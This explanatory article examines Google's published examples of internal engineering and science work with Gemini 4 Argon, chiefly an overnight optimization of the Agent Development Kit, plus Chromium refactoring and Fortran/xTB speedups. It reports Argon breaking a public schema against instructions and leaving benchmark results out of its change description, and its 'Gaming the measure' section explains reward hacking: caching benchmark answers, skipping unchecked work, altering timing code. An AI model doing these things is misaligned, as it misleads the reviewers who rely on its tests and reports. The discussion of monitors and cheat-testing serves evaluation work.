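# Google's internal use of Gemini 4 Argon in engineering and science

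## What Google reported and how its engineers use the model

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model from Google. It is a program trained on very large amounts of text and code, and it can answer questions, write software and operate other software. Google's engineers and scientists use it in their work. When Google launched Argon in the autumn of 2026, it published examples of this work, from web servers to enzyme design, and two figures on how the model had changed the flow of code at the company.

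Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave access only to selected cyber defenders. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for coding, office work and cyber defense. It was the first model in the Gemini 4 family, as Moon (2026) noted in *Google's First Gemini 4 Model Is 'Argon'*. On 13 October, a second post by Kavukcuoglu with the same main title announced the general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), called Argon Google's flagship and described the launch as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

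Argon was Google's flagship only briefly. Google soon added Carbon and Hydrogen, and on 18 November it added Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog that Google's new chart of the family omits Argon. In a comparison by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, Carbon scores above Argon on all but one of the tests that list a result for both. The internal examples therefore describe work that Google's staff did before mid-October, with a model that Google has since superseded.

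### How an agent works on a codebase

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a file, editing it or starting a program. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the result as text, such as the file's contents or an error message. The model then writes the next command. The loop can repeat hundreds of times without a person stepping in, until the model reports that the task is finished or someone stops it.

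Google launched Antigravity, its software for running coding agents, in November 2025 as part of its Gemini 3 update. Humphrey (2025), in *Google launches Antigravity, a new AI-powered IDE for autonomous agentic coding*, contrasted it with the assistants of the time, which sat in a chat panel beside the programmer's editor. Google wanted Antigravity's AI to do a developer's work by itself. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference that year, Kevin Hou of the Antigravity team described how models first became good at completing short pieces of code as a programmer typed, then at chat, and then at working as agents. In his view, new model abilities led to each new kind of product.

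*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Argon is used inside Google. The codebase is the source code of the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source framework for building agents, and has about 205,000 lines in nearly 800 files. In a single paragraph, the engineers asked Argon to make ADK add no noticeable delay to any agent, keep the public interface (the functions that other people's programs call) unchanged, and back each change with a test. They didn't tell Argon which functions were slow or suggest any fixes.

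Argon began by reading 12 files of guidelines in which the ADK team had recorded its coding conventions. It then measured ADK's speed before any change, as a baseline for judging later improvements. After that, it spent many hours editing, measuring and running tests. Reading took up a large part of the work. In an earlier two-hour attempt without guidelines, Argon spent 70 minutes measuring and reading code before it changed a line of ADK.

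The second run lasted 11 hours, and a run that long produces more text than a model can take in at once. Antigravity therefore periodically condenses the older part of the record, which risks losing the instructions. The engineers turned on a mode called /goal, which keeps the original goal in place each time the record is condensed, so that the agent continues until the task is done. The guidelines also save space by using a short index that points to longer files, and the agent opens only the ones it needs.

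Nobody supervised the run overnight. As a general safeguard for Argon, Google DeepMind says it is deploying monitors that follow the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and stop the model when necessary.

Google recommends Argon for only some programming tasks. In the launch text for Hydrogen, which Willison quotes, the company recommended Carbon and Argon for designing systems and untangling subtle bugs, and Hydrogen as the faster model for writing code, running tests and verifying changes.

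### From a proposed change to a release

The overnight run ended with a pull request, a proposal to add edits to the main version of a program. It contained six optimizations across 32 files. The engineers had asked for measurements from before and after the change, and had told Argon not to merge the edits, so a person would decide whether to accept them.

Automatic tests come first because they can catch many faults before anyone spends time reading the code. A unit test runs one small part of a program and compares the result with the expected one. ADK has 16,892 unit tests. Argon ran them all, and ran them again in the last minutes of the night after finding a bug in code it had written. In the earlier attempt, it had run only the 216 tests closest to the code it had changed, which is a much weaker check because an edit in one file can break something in a distant one.

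Code can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to write down, and a model can sometimes pass them with a trick that leaves the problem unsolved. In Google's measurements, attempts at shortcuts fell to 2% on coding benchmarks with Argon, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America of the company's 13 October post.

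After the tests, other engineers review the code and approve it, ask for corrections or reject it. They may find faults like one in the first ADK attempt, where Argon subtly altered the format in which ADK publicly describes its authentication data, although the goal included an instruction to leave the public interface alone. The second run followed the team's conventions much better, but reviewers still rejected four of its six optimizations. This result is not a reliable guide to how often Argon's code is accepted in general, because it comes from a single run that Google chose to publish for the launch. Reviewers may also reject code that works, for example if the gain is too small for the complexity it adds. Still, people did much of the selecting in this run, so the number of optimizations the agent proposed overstates how many Google accepted.

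Once reviewers approve a change, it goes into the shared codebase. Programmers on GitHub, the site that hosts ADK, call this merging. Google usually calls it submitting, and a code submission is a change that has gone in. An "agentic" submission is presumably one in which an agent did the work, though the term doesn't specify how much of it a person may have rewritten. The ADK code that passed review, including parts of the first attempt, went in as a public commit, a lasting record of which lines changed.

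A change reaches users at release, when the developers publish a new version or install the new code on their servers. Operators of large services usually start with a small share of the servers and watch for errors. If a fault appears, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, in which an engineer undoes the submitted change before anyone looks for the cause. If either ADK change had broken users' programs, the maintainers could have reversed it this way.

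A rollback therefore suggests that tests and reviewers missed something, but it is only a rough sign. Engineers sometimes roll back a sound change because it conflicts with someone else's work, and a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a rollback.

Anyone can read ADK's code on GitHub, but most of Google's products are built in a private codebase. Outsiders can't see proposed changes or rollbacks there, so they rely on what the company publishes.

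### The published examples

The table below lists the internal examples from the launch. Its figures come from *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* and, for ADK, from Weale and colleagues. "Not stated" marks details missing from the summary, which omits the work on YouTube, Wing and Fortran entirely. Wing, which makes delivery drones, is separate from Google, but Alphabet owns both.

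| Work | Reported result | Measured against | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the servers behind YouTube comments | Not stated | Not stated | Google's description; the server code is private |
| Reviewing Wing's drone simulator | Not stated | Not stated | Google's description |
| Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser: separating core webpage handling from an old folder of about 6 million lines | Months of refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) in weeks | Apparently an estimate of the time without Argon | Public source code |
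| Modernizing scientific code in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s | Not stated | Not stated | Google's description |
| Speeding up the Agent Development Kit | About 40% less time to prepare long sessions; 21% faster loading | ADK before the change | A detailed post and a public commit |
| Speeding up xTB, a quantum chemistry package | 2.3 times as fast | Not stated | A short statement; xTB's source code is public |
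| Running Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on the open-source software vLLM | 2.85 times as fast from end to end | Not stated | A short statement; vLLM's source code is public |
| Turning AlphaQubit, which corrects errors in quantum computers, into a single kernel (a small program that runs directly on an accelerator chip) | Nearly double the throughput, the work done per unit of time | Presumably the same version before the rewrite | A short statement; this version is internal |
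| Grad's conjecture, a problem in plasma physics | A broader class of counterexamples, from a Google team and Professor Matt Landreman | Presumably the counterexamples already known | A short statement |
| Designing serine esterases, a family of enzymes | Five new designs that showed catalytic activity in the laboratory | Not stated | A short statement |
| Code submissions by engineers using Argon in Antigravity | Over 35% more agentic submissions; nearly a third fewer rollbacks | Not stated | One sentence; the underlying records are private |

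The third column matters most for the speedups. If xTB became 2.3 times as fast as the version chemists normally run, on the same machine and with the same molecules, a calculation that took an hour now takes about 26 minutes. If Google compared it with a slow or unusual configuration, chemists might gain much less. Readers can check this from public source code only if they also know which changes came from Argon and how Google timed them. For ADK, Weale and colleagues link to the commit, so anyone can run the code from before and after it and compare.

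## Performance tuning: YouTube's comment servers and the Agent Development Kit

Google's engineers used Argon to tune the servers behind YouTube comments. Tuning makes a program run faster or use fewer computing resources without changing its results. A popular service runs the same code on many machines, so a saving too small for viewers to notice can still free a lot of hardware. The size of the gain for YouTube is unclear.

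A figure is available for a similar project, in which Argon agents searched measurements of running programs from all of Google's data centers for wasted memory. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that this had freed more than 300 tebibytes by the end of September. That is about the memory of 600 servers with 512 gibibytes each. According to Jarvis AI's *Gemini 4 Argon zlevňuje cache o 95 procent* (2026), an article on a Czech AI news site, Google estimates the total possible saving at between 500 tebibytes and one pebibyte (1,024 tebibytes). On that estimate, the agents had already freed roughly 30% to 60% of what they could. Neither article gives the total memory in Google's data centers, so the share saved is unclear.

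### How engineers tune a server

Operators of large services generally follow the steps described here. Google's engineers may have divided them between themselves and Argon in various ways.

Tuning starts with a profile, a record of where a program spends its time or memory. Most profilers take samples by interrupting the program many times a second and noting which function is running. A function that appears in 8% of the samples uses about 8% of the processor time. Sampling slows a program so little that companies can leave it on while servers handle real users.

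However, samples of processor time don't show how long a program waits. A request to a comment server may have to wait for a database, or for another request to finish changing the same data. It uses almost no processor time while it waits, so it hardly appears in the profile even if the wait makes the page slow. *Argus* (Nitu, Songara and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the gaps in existing profilers. Other tools time each call from start to finish, but they can slow down the program they measure. In a test that made 2.6 million calls to one function in three seconds, a standard Linux tracing tool added 11.9 microseconds to each call, or about 31 seconds of extra work in total. A lighter probe added 201 nanoseconds per call, or about half a second in total.

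Engineers use a profile to look for inefficient code paths or poor settings. Settings include the number of requests a server handles at once and the size of its cache, the store of recent results kept in memory. Settings are easier to change than code, but they affect one another. For example, a larger cache reduces database queries but leaves less memory for everything else.

The engineers then test the change under load, by sending recorded or artificial requests to a test server at a rising rate. A server that is fast when idle can become very slow when busy, because requests start to queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average response time is

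T = t / (1 − u)

where t is the average time the server needs to handle a request, and u is the share of the time that it is busy. Suppose t is 10 milliseconds. The average response then takes 20 milliseconds when the server is busy half the time, 50 when it is busy 80% of the time, and 100 at 90%. If an engineer cuts t by 10%, to 9 milliseconds, a server that was busy 80% of the time is now busy 72% of the time with the same traffic. The average response falls from 50 milliseconds to about 32. Alternatively, the operator can keep response times as they were and switch off some machines. Real servers have many processors and less regular traffic, so the numbers differ, but response times also climb steeply as they approach full use.

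Once the change is live on a few machines, engineers compare them with machines that still run the old version, using the same time of day because traffic varies. They look at processor time per request, which determines the cost, and at the slowest requests, often the slowest 1%, because an average can hide them. If a page needs answers to 100 separate requests and each has a 1% chance of being slow, 63% of pages will wait for at least one slow answer (1 − 0.99^100). A change that saves processor time can therefore make the service worse for most users. If both measures look good, the engineers extend the change to more machines in stages.

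### Google's automated tuning before Argon

Google had automated parts of this work by 2025. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) described a system that searches Google's codebase of billions of lines for wasteful code. The system, short for Efficient Code Optimizer, uses engineers' past edits that made programs faster to build a dictionary of wasteful patterns, such as copying data unnecessarily. It looks for similar code elsewhere, and a language model that Google trained further for this purpose rewrites that code. ECO checks each edit, sends it to human reviewers and measures its effect in production.

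By the time of the paper, Google had accepted more than 6,400 of ECO's edits, which changed over 25,000 lines in total, or about four lines per edit. More than 99.5% of the edits succeeded in production. They saved the equivalent of over 500,000 processor cores in an average quarter, adjusted for differences between types of machine.

AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, improved how Google assigns work to machines. Its language model proposes variants of a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the basis for further variants. Google's scheduling software, Borg, fits jobs with different processor and memory needs onto the available machines. If the jobs on a machine fill its memory but use only half its processors, the other half sits idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine for each job. Google tested the formula in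 a simulator on past workloads, then deployed it across its data centers, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

In both cases, people had narrowed the problem beforehand. ECO looks for kinds of waste that engineers have fixed before, and AlphaEvolve needs a test that can score every variant. But in the overnight run on ADK, Argon had to work out for itself what was slow.

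### The two-hour attempt

ADK sits between a developer's program and a language model. At each turn of a conversation, it loads what has happened so far, prepares a request, sends it to the model and records the answer. Any time ADK takes adds to the model's own. The goal the engineers wrote for Argon covered startup, long sessions, and setups with several agents or a workflow of fixed steps. It also required Argon to keep what the model receives unchanged, because sending the model less of the conversation would be an easy way to save time but might make its answers worse.

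In the first attempt, Argon produced a benchmark script after 7 minutes. Through 70 minutes of measuring and reading, Argon found two bottlenecks, one in how ADK copied sessions and the other in how it loaded packages. Both findings led to changes that Google later shipped.

Argon wrote its own routine to speed up copying, but it mishandled some mock events (stand-ins that tests use in place of real ones). A custom function that Argon attached to ADK's authentication data also changed the data's public format (its schema). Other companies' programs may check data against such a schema, so even a small change can make them reject data they used to accept. Argon also ran few of the unit tests and left the benchmark results out of its description of the code change.

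Weale and colleagues attribute these faults to Argon's lack of information about how the ADK team reviews code. That could reasonably explain the missing benchmark results, and perhaps the small number of tests. It explains the schema change less well, because the goal already ruled out changes to the public interface. Argon either didn't detect that its edit changed the schema or didn't treat the schema as part of the interface. An engineer who writes a goal like this can't assume the agent will identify every case the goal covers.

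### The overnight run

Argon started the 11-hour run at 9:11 p.m. The first guidelines it read included a rule on private modules, whose names begin with an underscore to show that outsiders should not rely on them, and the team's checks for delayed loading of packages. The checks were useful because loading was one of the bottlenecks from the first attempt.

It then measured ADK on four workloads:

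- starting the package
- a conversation of 200 steps
- a test program in which 20 agents hand tasks to one another
- a workflow of 12 connected steps, run 30 times

The choice of workloads affects what an agent can find. For example, copying a three-message conversation takes almost no time, so a benchmark with only short conversations would not have shown that copying long ones is slow.

Speeding up the slow copying could break other code. Other parts of ADK might rely on two objects sharing a piece of data, and tests might replace a function that the new code no longer called. Weale and colleagues say that making the change safely required tracing callers, test stand-ins and shared data across 40 files, which no profiler does. A language model has an advantage over older optimization tools here because it can read code that a profiler would never flag as slow.

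Near the end of the night, Argon found and corrected a bug in its own code for a cache used in setups with several agents. The descriptions of the two changes Google shipped don't mention this cache, so it was probably part of a proposal that the reviewers rejected.

The second run was clearly better than the first, but the reason is unclear. The engineers had added the guidelines, /goal mode and a request for changes that the maintainers would approve, and the run was more than five times as long. With only one run of each kind, any of these differences could account for most of the improvement, and some of it could be luck.

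### What the reviewers accepted

The larger of the two accepted changes is in the part of ADK that keeps conversations in memory. Whenever a program requested a conversation, ADK made a deep copy of it, including every nested object, so that the program could modify its copy without changing the stored original. But ADK copied the whole history before selecting the events the program had requested. It copied every event even when a program requested only a list of conversations without their contents.

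With Argon's change, ADK now selects events before copying them, so it copies only the ones it needs. This doesn't speed up programs that need the full history, so Argon also replaced the copying routine. The old routine came from Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, and had to work for any kind of object. Argon wrote a faster one for ADK's sessions and events. It handles objects that refer back to themselves, which could otherwise trap a copying routine in a loop. It also preserves shared data and the stand-ins that had caused problems in the first attempt.

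Argon's change cut the measured time before ADK's first request to the model by about 40%, both after 50 turns and after 150, so it saves more milliseconds in longer sessions. The equal percentages also suggest that the remaining time still grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose each turn adds one event and ADK copies the whole history once per turn. Over n turns it copies n(n + 1)/2 events, which is 1,275 for 50 turns and 11,325 for 150, or about nine times as many for a conversation three times as long. If each copy takes 40% less time, the total also falls by 40%, but it still grows about ninefold between 50 and 150 turns. To stop this growth, ADK would have to avoid copying old events at every turn.

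ADK's in-memory storage loses its contents when the program stops, so developers who need to keep conversations use a database. The 40% figure doesn't apply to them because reading from a database adds its own overhead.

The other accepted change made ADK faster to import. Importing a Python package runs its code and that of every package it imports in turn. Importing ADK used to load software for live audio and video, recording detailed traces of a program's activity and running a web server, even if the developer only wanted a simple text agent. Argon changed ADK to load these packages only when a program needs them, which cut the time for a cold import, the first one after a program starts, by 21%, according to InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026).

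For an agent that uses live audio, the change mostly moves the wait from startup to the first use. A missing or broken package also causes an error later than before, perhaps during a conversation. The change helps most when programs start often, as on cloud services that launch a new copy when traffic rises, and makes almost no difference to a server that starts once a week.

Weale and colleagues write that the two accepted changes solved ADK's core bottlenecks cleanly. The four rejected proposals therefore probably dealt with smaller costs.

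### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

A 40% saving in preparation time doesn't make an agent 40% faster, because preparation is only part of each turn. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. The term 1 − p is the unchanged time, and p/s is the time the improved part still takes.

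Suppose preparation takes 2% of a turn, so p is 0.02. Cutting preparation time by 40% leaves 60% of it, so s is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The whole turn then takes 0.98 + 0.012 = 0.992 times as long, a saving of 0.8%. In a five-second turn, that is 40 milliseconds, which a user is unlikely to notice. Even if Argon had eliminated preparation, the saving would have been only 2%. If preparation took 20% of a turn, perhaps because the conversation was very long and the model very fast, the same change would save 8%.

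The operator of a server may see a much larger effect than the user, because the server does little while it waits for the model. Suppose that in the five-second turn, ADK uses the processor for 100 milliseconds to prepare the request and another 100 for other work, then spends the remaining 4.8 seconds waiting for the model. Preparation's share of the time, p, is 2% of the user's wait but 50% of the processor time. Cutting preparation by 40% lowers the processor time from 200 milliseconds to 160, a saving of 20%. If processors are what limits the server, it can handle 25% more conversations.

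The gain from tuning a comment server depends on what Google wanted to improve. Speeding up a function that uses 5% of the processor time can save at most 5% of the processors, and it may not make the page load faster for a viewer if the page is waiting for a database.

### Noise, baselines and unrealistic benchmarks

Speed measurements vary from run to run because other programs use the same machine and its processor changes speed as it heats up. If single runs typically vary by 5%, it takes about 200 runs of each version to detect a 1% improvement with reasonable confidence, but only a few to detect a 40% improvement. This variation is therefore unlikely to explain the ADK result, but it can be a serious problem when measuring the small gains that make up most tuning of a mature server.

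Agents make the problem worse because they can try so many edits. If an agent tries 20 edits that have no effect, times each one once and keeps the fastest, the same 5% variation will make the winner look about 9% faster on average. The remedy is to time the winner again in new runs.

An agent also needs a baseline to detect a slowdown. Nitu and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, tested this with Argus, a profiler that uses a language model to look for the cause of slowdowns in the Linux operating system. Argus first measures a program on an otherwise idle machine, then again under a disturbance, such as another program competing for memory. It follows only the parts of Linux that have become clearly slower. A map of the operating system's code keeps the model from suggesting functions that don't exist.

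The researchers combined five programs with four disturbances and ran each combination three times. Argus misidentified the code responsible in one of the 60 runs. A version with the same map and measurements but no idle-machine baseline was wrong in 19. The model was wrong in 27 runs when it relied on its own knowledge and in 31 when it had only the map. Adding the baseline raised the median diagnosis time from about 29 seconds to about 31.

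These counts include only wrong answers, so a system that often gives no answer looks better than it should. In a separate case study, Argus found no bottleneck in any of three runs of a program that did slow down, because its map omitted the code that caused the slowdown. Even so, a drop from 19 wrong answers to one is large for such a simple precaution, and it supports Argon's decision to measure ADK before editing anything.

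The choice of baseline also affects how large a speedup looks. One of Argon's largest reported gains at Google is in libgav1, the company's open-source video decoder. Riley reports that agents rewrote 32,000 lines of its most speed-critical code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The decoder became 2.7 times as fast as the earlier Rust version the agents had started from, and its video output didn't change. The new decoder is 35% faster than the original C++ one if the earlier Rust version ran at half the original's speed, but still slower if it ran at a quarter.

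Finally, a benchmark may not resemble real use. A cache that works very well in a test that repeats the same request may be nearly useless when every user asks for something different, so operators try a change on a few live machines even after a good load test. Google can't do this with ADK because it runs on other people's computers. The four workloads in the overnight run are plausible, but a company whose agents hold short conversations and keep them in a database would see much less benefit than the published figures suggest.

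### Gaming the measure

An agent can also raise its score without making the program faster. It might store the answers to the benchmark's inputs, skip work that the tests don't check, or alter the code that does the timing. Programmers call this gaming the measure or, when it arises from training, reward hacking. It need not involve intent to deceive, because a shortcut that raises the score fits the task as written if the task is only to raise the score.

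If Google's figure of 2% for shortcut attempts on coding benchmarks means 2% of tasks, Argon tried a shortcut on about one task in 50. The rate could be higher in performance work. On most coding benchmarks, an agent has nothing more to gain once its program passes a set of tests. In an optimization task, the score can always go up a little further, and a long run gives the agent many chances to try a shortcut.

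Review was probably the ADK engineers' best protection against shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for, because a reviewer can see that a function returns a stored answer even if every test passes.

### Independent results on long optimization runs

*BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Microsoft and several universities, introduced a benchmark called PerfRace. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must speed up a real open-source project without changing what the project does. The largest groups are developer tools, with 30 tasks, and data systems, with 25, while others involve scientific simulations, graphics or encryption. In one task, the agent must make a compiler called CCC compile the database software SQLite faster.

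As in the ADK run, nobody tells the agent which part of the program is slow. It receives the project and a fixed workload, and it can submit its work for scoring at any time. The score is the speedup over the original program, or zero if the results are wrong. The researchers take the best score so far at each point in the run. An agent that finds no speedup scores 1, because the unmodified program counts as the first submission.

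The researchers began with 103,475 projects in which coding agents had been active between May and August 2026, and used automatic filters to narrow them to 239. An agent and a human reviewer then built each task together, which took about nine hours on average. They ran the programs repeatedly to separate real speedups from chance. To test the scoring code, the agent also tried to cheat on each task, for instance by returning fixed answers or skipping work, and the reviewer had the code corrected where necessary. The benchmark scores agents in a separate environment, with additional correctness checks that they can't see.

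Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much depends on the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and decides what it sees. Antigravity plays this role for Argon. They kept the model the same and compared four ways of handling the harness on 50 of the tasks, with three runs per task:

| Approach | What happens to the harness | Speedup after four hours |
|---|---|---|
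| Harness Evolution | Improved beforehand on other tasks, then left alone | 1.28 times |
| Frozen Harness | Never changes | 1.44 times |
| Harness Scaling | An outside program revises it between attempts at the same task | 1.54 times |
| BoxBox | The agent revises it during the task, whenever it chooses | 1.70 times |

With BoxBox, the agent can call a command that pauses its work. It then reviews what it has done, looking for failures and repeated steps. It can revise its harness in response, for example by combining commands it often uses together into a new tool. A separate program checks the revised harness, loads it and lets the agent continue where it stopped. If the new version doesn't work, the old one stays in place.

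The results make it plausible that an agent working alone for hours can find substantial speedups in unfamiliar code. Even with the unchanged harness, the overall speedup of 1.44 cuts a workload's running time by about 31%, and a speedup of 1.70 cuts it by 41%. These figures apply to a whole workload, whereas the 40% for ADK applies to one part of a turn. But the researchers deliberately looked beyond mature, heavily maintained projects for code that nobody had optimized much. Specialists have worked on YouTube's servers for years, so an agent would probably find less to improve there.

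The comparison of harnesses supports the idea that Argon did better in the overnight ADK run partly because of the changes around it, such as the guidelines and the pinned goal. But in PerfRace, general lessons from other projects lowered the agents' result from 1.44 times with the unchanged harness to 1.28 times. The ADK guidelines came from the team that maintains the code, and they may have helped because they were so specific. A company that copied them for a different project might not see the same improvement.

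PerfRace scores may overstate what a software team would gain, because the benchmark has no equivalent of the ADK reviewers. Any change that keeps the results correct and makes the workload faster counts in full, even if it makes the code much harder to understand. The benchmark also measures speed on the same workload that the agent can run while it works, so some of the gains may not carry over to other inputs.

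## Modernizing old code: Chromium and scientific Fortran

ADK is a young codebase with written conventions and thousands of unit tests. Much of the software people depend on is older and far harder to change. Google's other examples include old code in the Chromium browser and in scientific Fortran programs.

### Why old code is hard to change

Programmers often avoid editing old code because they can't predict what else will break. A search will find where one function calls another by name, but connections through shared data are much harder to see. Old Fortran programs keep shared data in COMMON blocks, areas of memory that any routine can read and overwrite. Each routine declares a block's contents separately, and the declarations can differ.

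*An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GAMESS, a quantum chemistry package that scientists have developed since 1977. One routine declared a block as two integers, and another declared the same block as four. The program had worked for years because the two routines used separate parts of the block. A programmer who rearranged the block to suit one routine could have broken the other without opening its file.

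Good tests would reveal such a mistake, but many old programs have few or none. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, a September 2026 post by the French AI company Mistral, describes a European energy operator's underground reservoir simulator, which had 40,000 lines of Fortran, no test suite and no central documentation.

The people who could explain the code have often left. Turner (2026) points out in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* that this is common in universities, because a researcher who moves to a new post usually has no duty to maintain the old software. A strange line may be a mistake, or it may work around a fault in a compiler from 1990 (a compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run). The next programmer can't tell which, so they leave the line alone and write new code around it, which makes the program even harder to understand.

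An agent can read far more code than a person has time for and can trace a piece of data through hundreds of files, but it can't recover why the code was written a certain way if nobody recorded the reason.

### Separating web pages from the rest of Chrome

The Chrome team used Argon to separate the core handling of web pages from an old folder that holds about 6 million of Chromium's roughly 40 million lines of code. The work covered hundreds of files and took a few weeks, according to *Google prezentuje model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine. Chromium is much larger than the 800,000 lines of operating-system core that Antipov (2026), in *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси*, described as a proving ground for Argon.

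Judging by Chromium's general structure, the entangled 6-million-line folder is probably chrome or its largest subfolder, since both the size and the description fit. The chrome folder contains the browser around the page, including tabs, windows, bookmarks and the password manager. A separate part of Chromium, called content, loads and runs web pages.

Chromium represents each live page as an object, which combines data in memory with the functions that work on it. Many browser features, such as translation, password filling and requests to use the camera, attach to this object. When programmers wrote the older features, a page was nearly always in a tab of an ordinary browser window, so they could safely rely on that in their code.

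Suppose the translation feature has to show a small box that offers to translate the page. It finds the page's window and toolbar, then places the box under the toolbar. In a side panel, the page has no tab and perhaps no toolbar, so the lookup fails. Engineers usually solve this with an interface, a short list of operations such as "show this box". Tabs, side panels and floating windows each supply their own version of these operations. The translation feature calls the interface and works the same way in all of them.

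The browser can now move a page by disconnecting the page object from one container and connecting it to another. The object stays in memory with its running scripts, its video and whatever the user has typed. Without this separation, the simplest solution is to close the page and reload it in the new place, which can interrupt a call or erase a half-written form. Chrome could already move a live tab between two ordinary windows because both are the same kind of container, but moves involving side panels and floating windows are harder.

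*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* adds that the change eliminates a category of browser crashes, but doesn't name the category. The most likely cause is a fault called use-after-free, in which one part of a program deletes an object while another part still holds its memory address. If the translation feature has stored its window's address, and the user moves the page elsewhere and closes the window, the feature may later read memory that now contains something else. The browser often crashes as a result, and attackers can sometimes exploit the fault. A feature that never stores the window's address can't fail this way. Chromium has many other objects whose addresses can go out of date, so the change would remove only one source of these crashes.

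*Google used Gemini 4 Argon* (Cubbins, 2026) presented the crashes as already eliminated. Google's own claim was partly a forecast, since the company said the change will let pages move without reloading. Crash reports from before and after the release would show whether the crashes have stopped.

Cubbins also wrote that Google had untangled 6 million lines, which could exaggerate how much Argon edited. ADK has about 256 lines per file. If the old Chromium folder is similar, it has around 23,000 files, and a few hundred would be only a few percent of them. Many edits in this kind of work are also short, such as replacing a call to a window with a call to an interface. The hard part is finding every place that needs an edit and ordering the changes so that the browser still works after each step. The compiler helps with the search because, once an engineer removes a connection between two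 parts, it reports an error wherever the code still uses that connection. An agent can then work through the list. The compiler doesn't detect that two objects are now destroyed in the wrong order, so engineers need tests and review for that.

Google's claim that Argon did months of work in weeks is plausible for a task with so much searching and repetition. But the months are an estimate, since nobody did the same refactoring without Argon, and estimates for large software projects are often wrong. It is also unclear whether the weeks include the time engineers spent planning the new structure and reviewing the edits. Chromium's change history and code reviews are public, so a list of the relevant changes would let outsiders count the edits, see who corrected them and check how many Google later rolled back. Neither iMagazine nor *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* identifies those changes,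 so they are hard to pick out from the thousands of others Chromium receives.

### Why scientists still use Fortran

Google gave much less detail about its Fortran work. It listed modernizing old scientific code among Argon's internal uses, but the program, the task and the result are unclear.

IBM designed Fortran for numerical calculation. Climate and weather models still use it, as do many chemistry programs and the linear algebra libraries that much of scientific computing depends on. Fortran compilers produce fast numerical code, and new versions of the language mostly accept old programs. A program from 1985 may still compile today, so its owners have no deadline for rewriting it. Scientists have also spent decades comparing these programs with experiments, and they would have to test a rewritten version before trusting it as much.

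As a result, much of the code still follows Fortran 77, a standard from the 1970s. Each statement must fit within certain columns, a layout that comes from punched cards. GO TO statements jump between numbered lines, which makes the order of execution hard to follow. COMMON blocks cause trouble on modern hardware because two processors running the same routine at once may overwrite each other's data.

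The least invasive way to modernize such a program is to keep the old code and wrap it in a new interface. In *Scientists are using artificial intelligence and large language models*, a discussion on a Fortran forum, a programmer describes using Anthropic's Claude to make a program from 1982 callable from Python. A team can also convert the code to a newer version of Fortran, replacing constructs that hinder further work.

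Translation to another language is more drastic. The developers of Psi4, another quantum chemistry package, spent several person-years rewriting it from Fortran to C++ in the early 2010s, according to Shen and colleagues. Language models may reduce this effort. Dickman (2025) reported in *Translate Fortran to C++ with AI and RAG* that a 20-person team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was trying to show that language models can translate the laboratory's old code. In *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++*, Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues tested openly available models as a step towards an agent for this work.

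Finally, a team can move the heaviest calculations to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple operations at once. This often requires doing the calculations in a different order, which makes it the hardest kind of modernization to check.

### The xTB speedup

One of Google's examples, the chemistry package xTB, is written mainly in Fortran, according to the software index ecosyste.ms. It comes from Stefan Grimme's research group in Germany. Its methods replace the parts of a quantum calculation that take the most computing time with simpler formulas, whose parameters the developers have fitted in advance. This makes it useful for large molecules and for studies that need thousands of calculations.

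The 2.3-times speedup applies to predicting three-dimensional structures, according to iMagazine. In such a calculation, the program starts from a rough arrangement of atoms, computes the force on each one, moves them slightly and repeats until the forces are close to zero.

iMagazine also gives a figure of 1.8 times for conformer searches. Conformers are the different shapes that one molecule can take when parts of it rotate around their bonds. A drug molecule may have hundreds, and chemists usually want the ones with the lowest energy. xtb docs' *xTB related Publications* includes CREST, a program that automates this search. At 1.8 times the speed, a search that used to take ten hours takes about five and a half.

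The smaller gain would make sense if a search also includes work that Argon didn't speed up. By Amdahl's law, the two figures are consistent if about 79% of the search time was spent in code that became 2.3 times as fast. It is unclear what Argon changed in the code, so the figures could also come from separate changes.

Developers had already worked to speed up xTB. The release notes in grimme-lab's *xtb version 6.4.0* list improvements that developers had carried over from its GPU routines to its CPU routines. If Google compared Argon's version with a recent release, the gain came on top of that work.

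xTB probably isn't the example Google meant by old scientific Fortran. Its methods date from the mid-2010s onward, so it is young by the standards of the field, and Google reported a gain in speed, which doesn't require any modernization of the code. Still, Google may have used one project to illustrate both.
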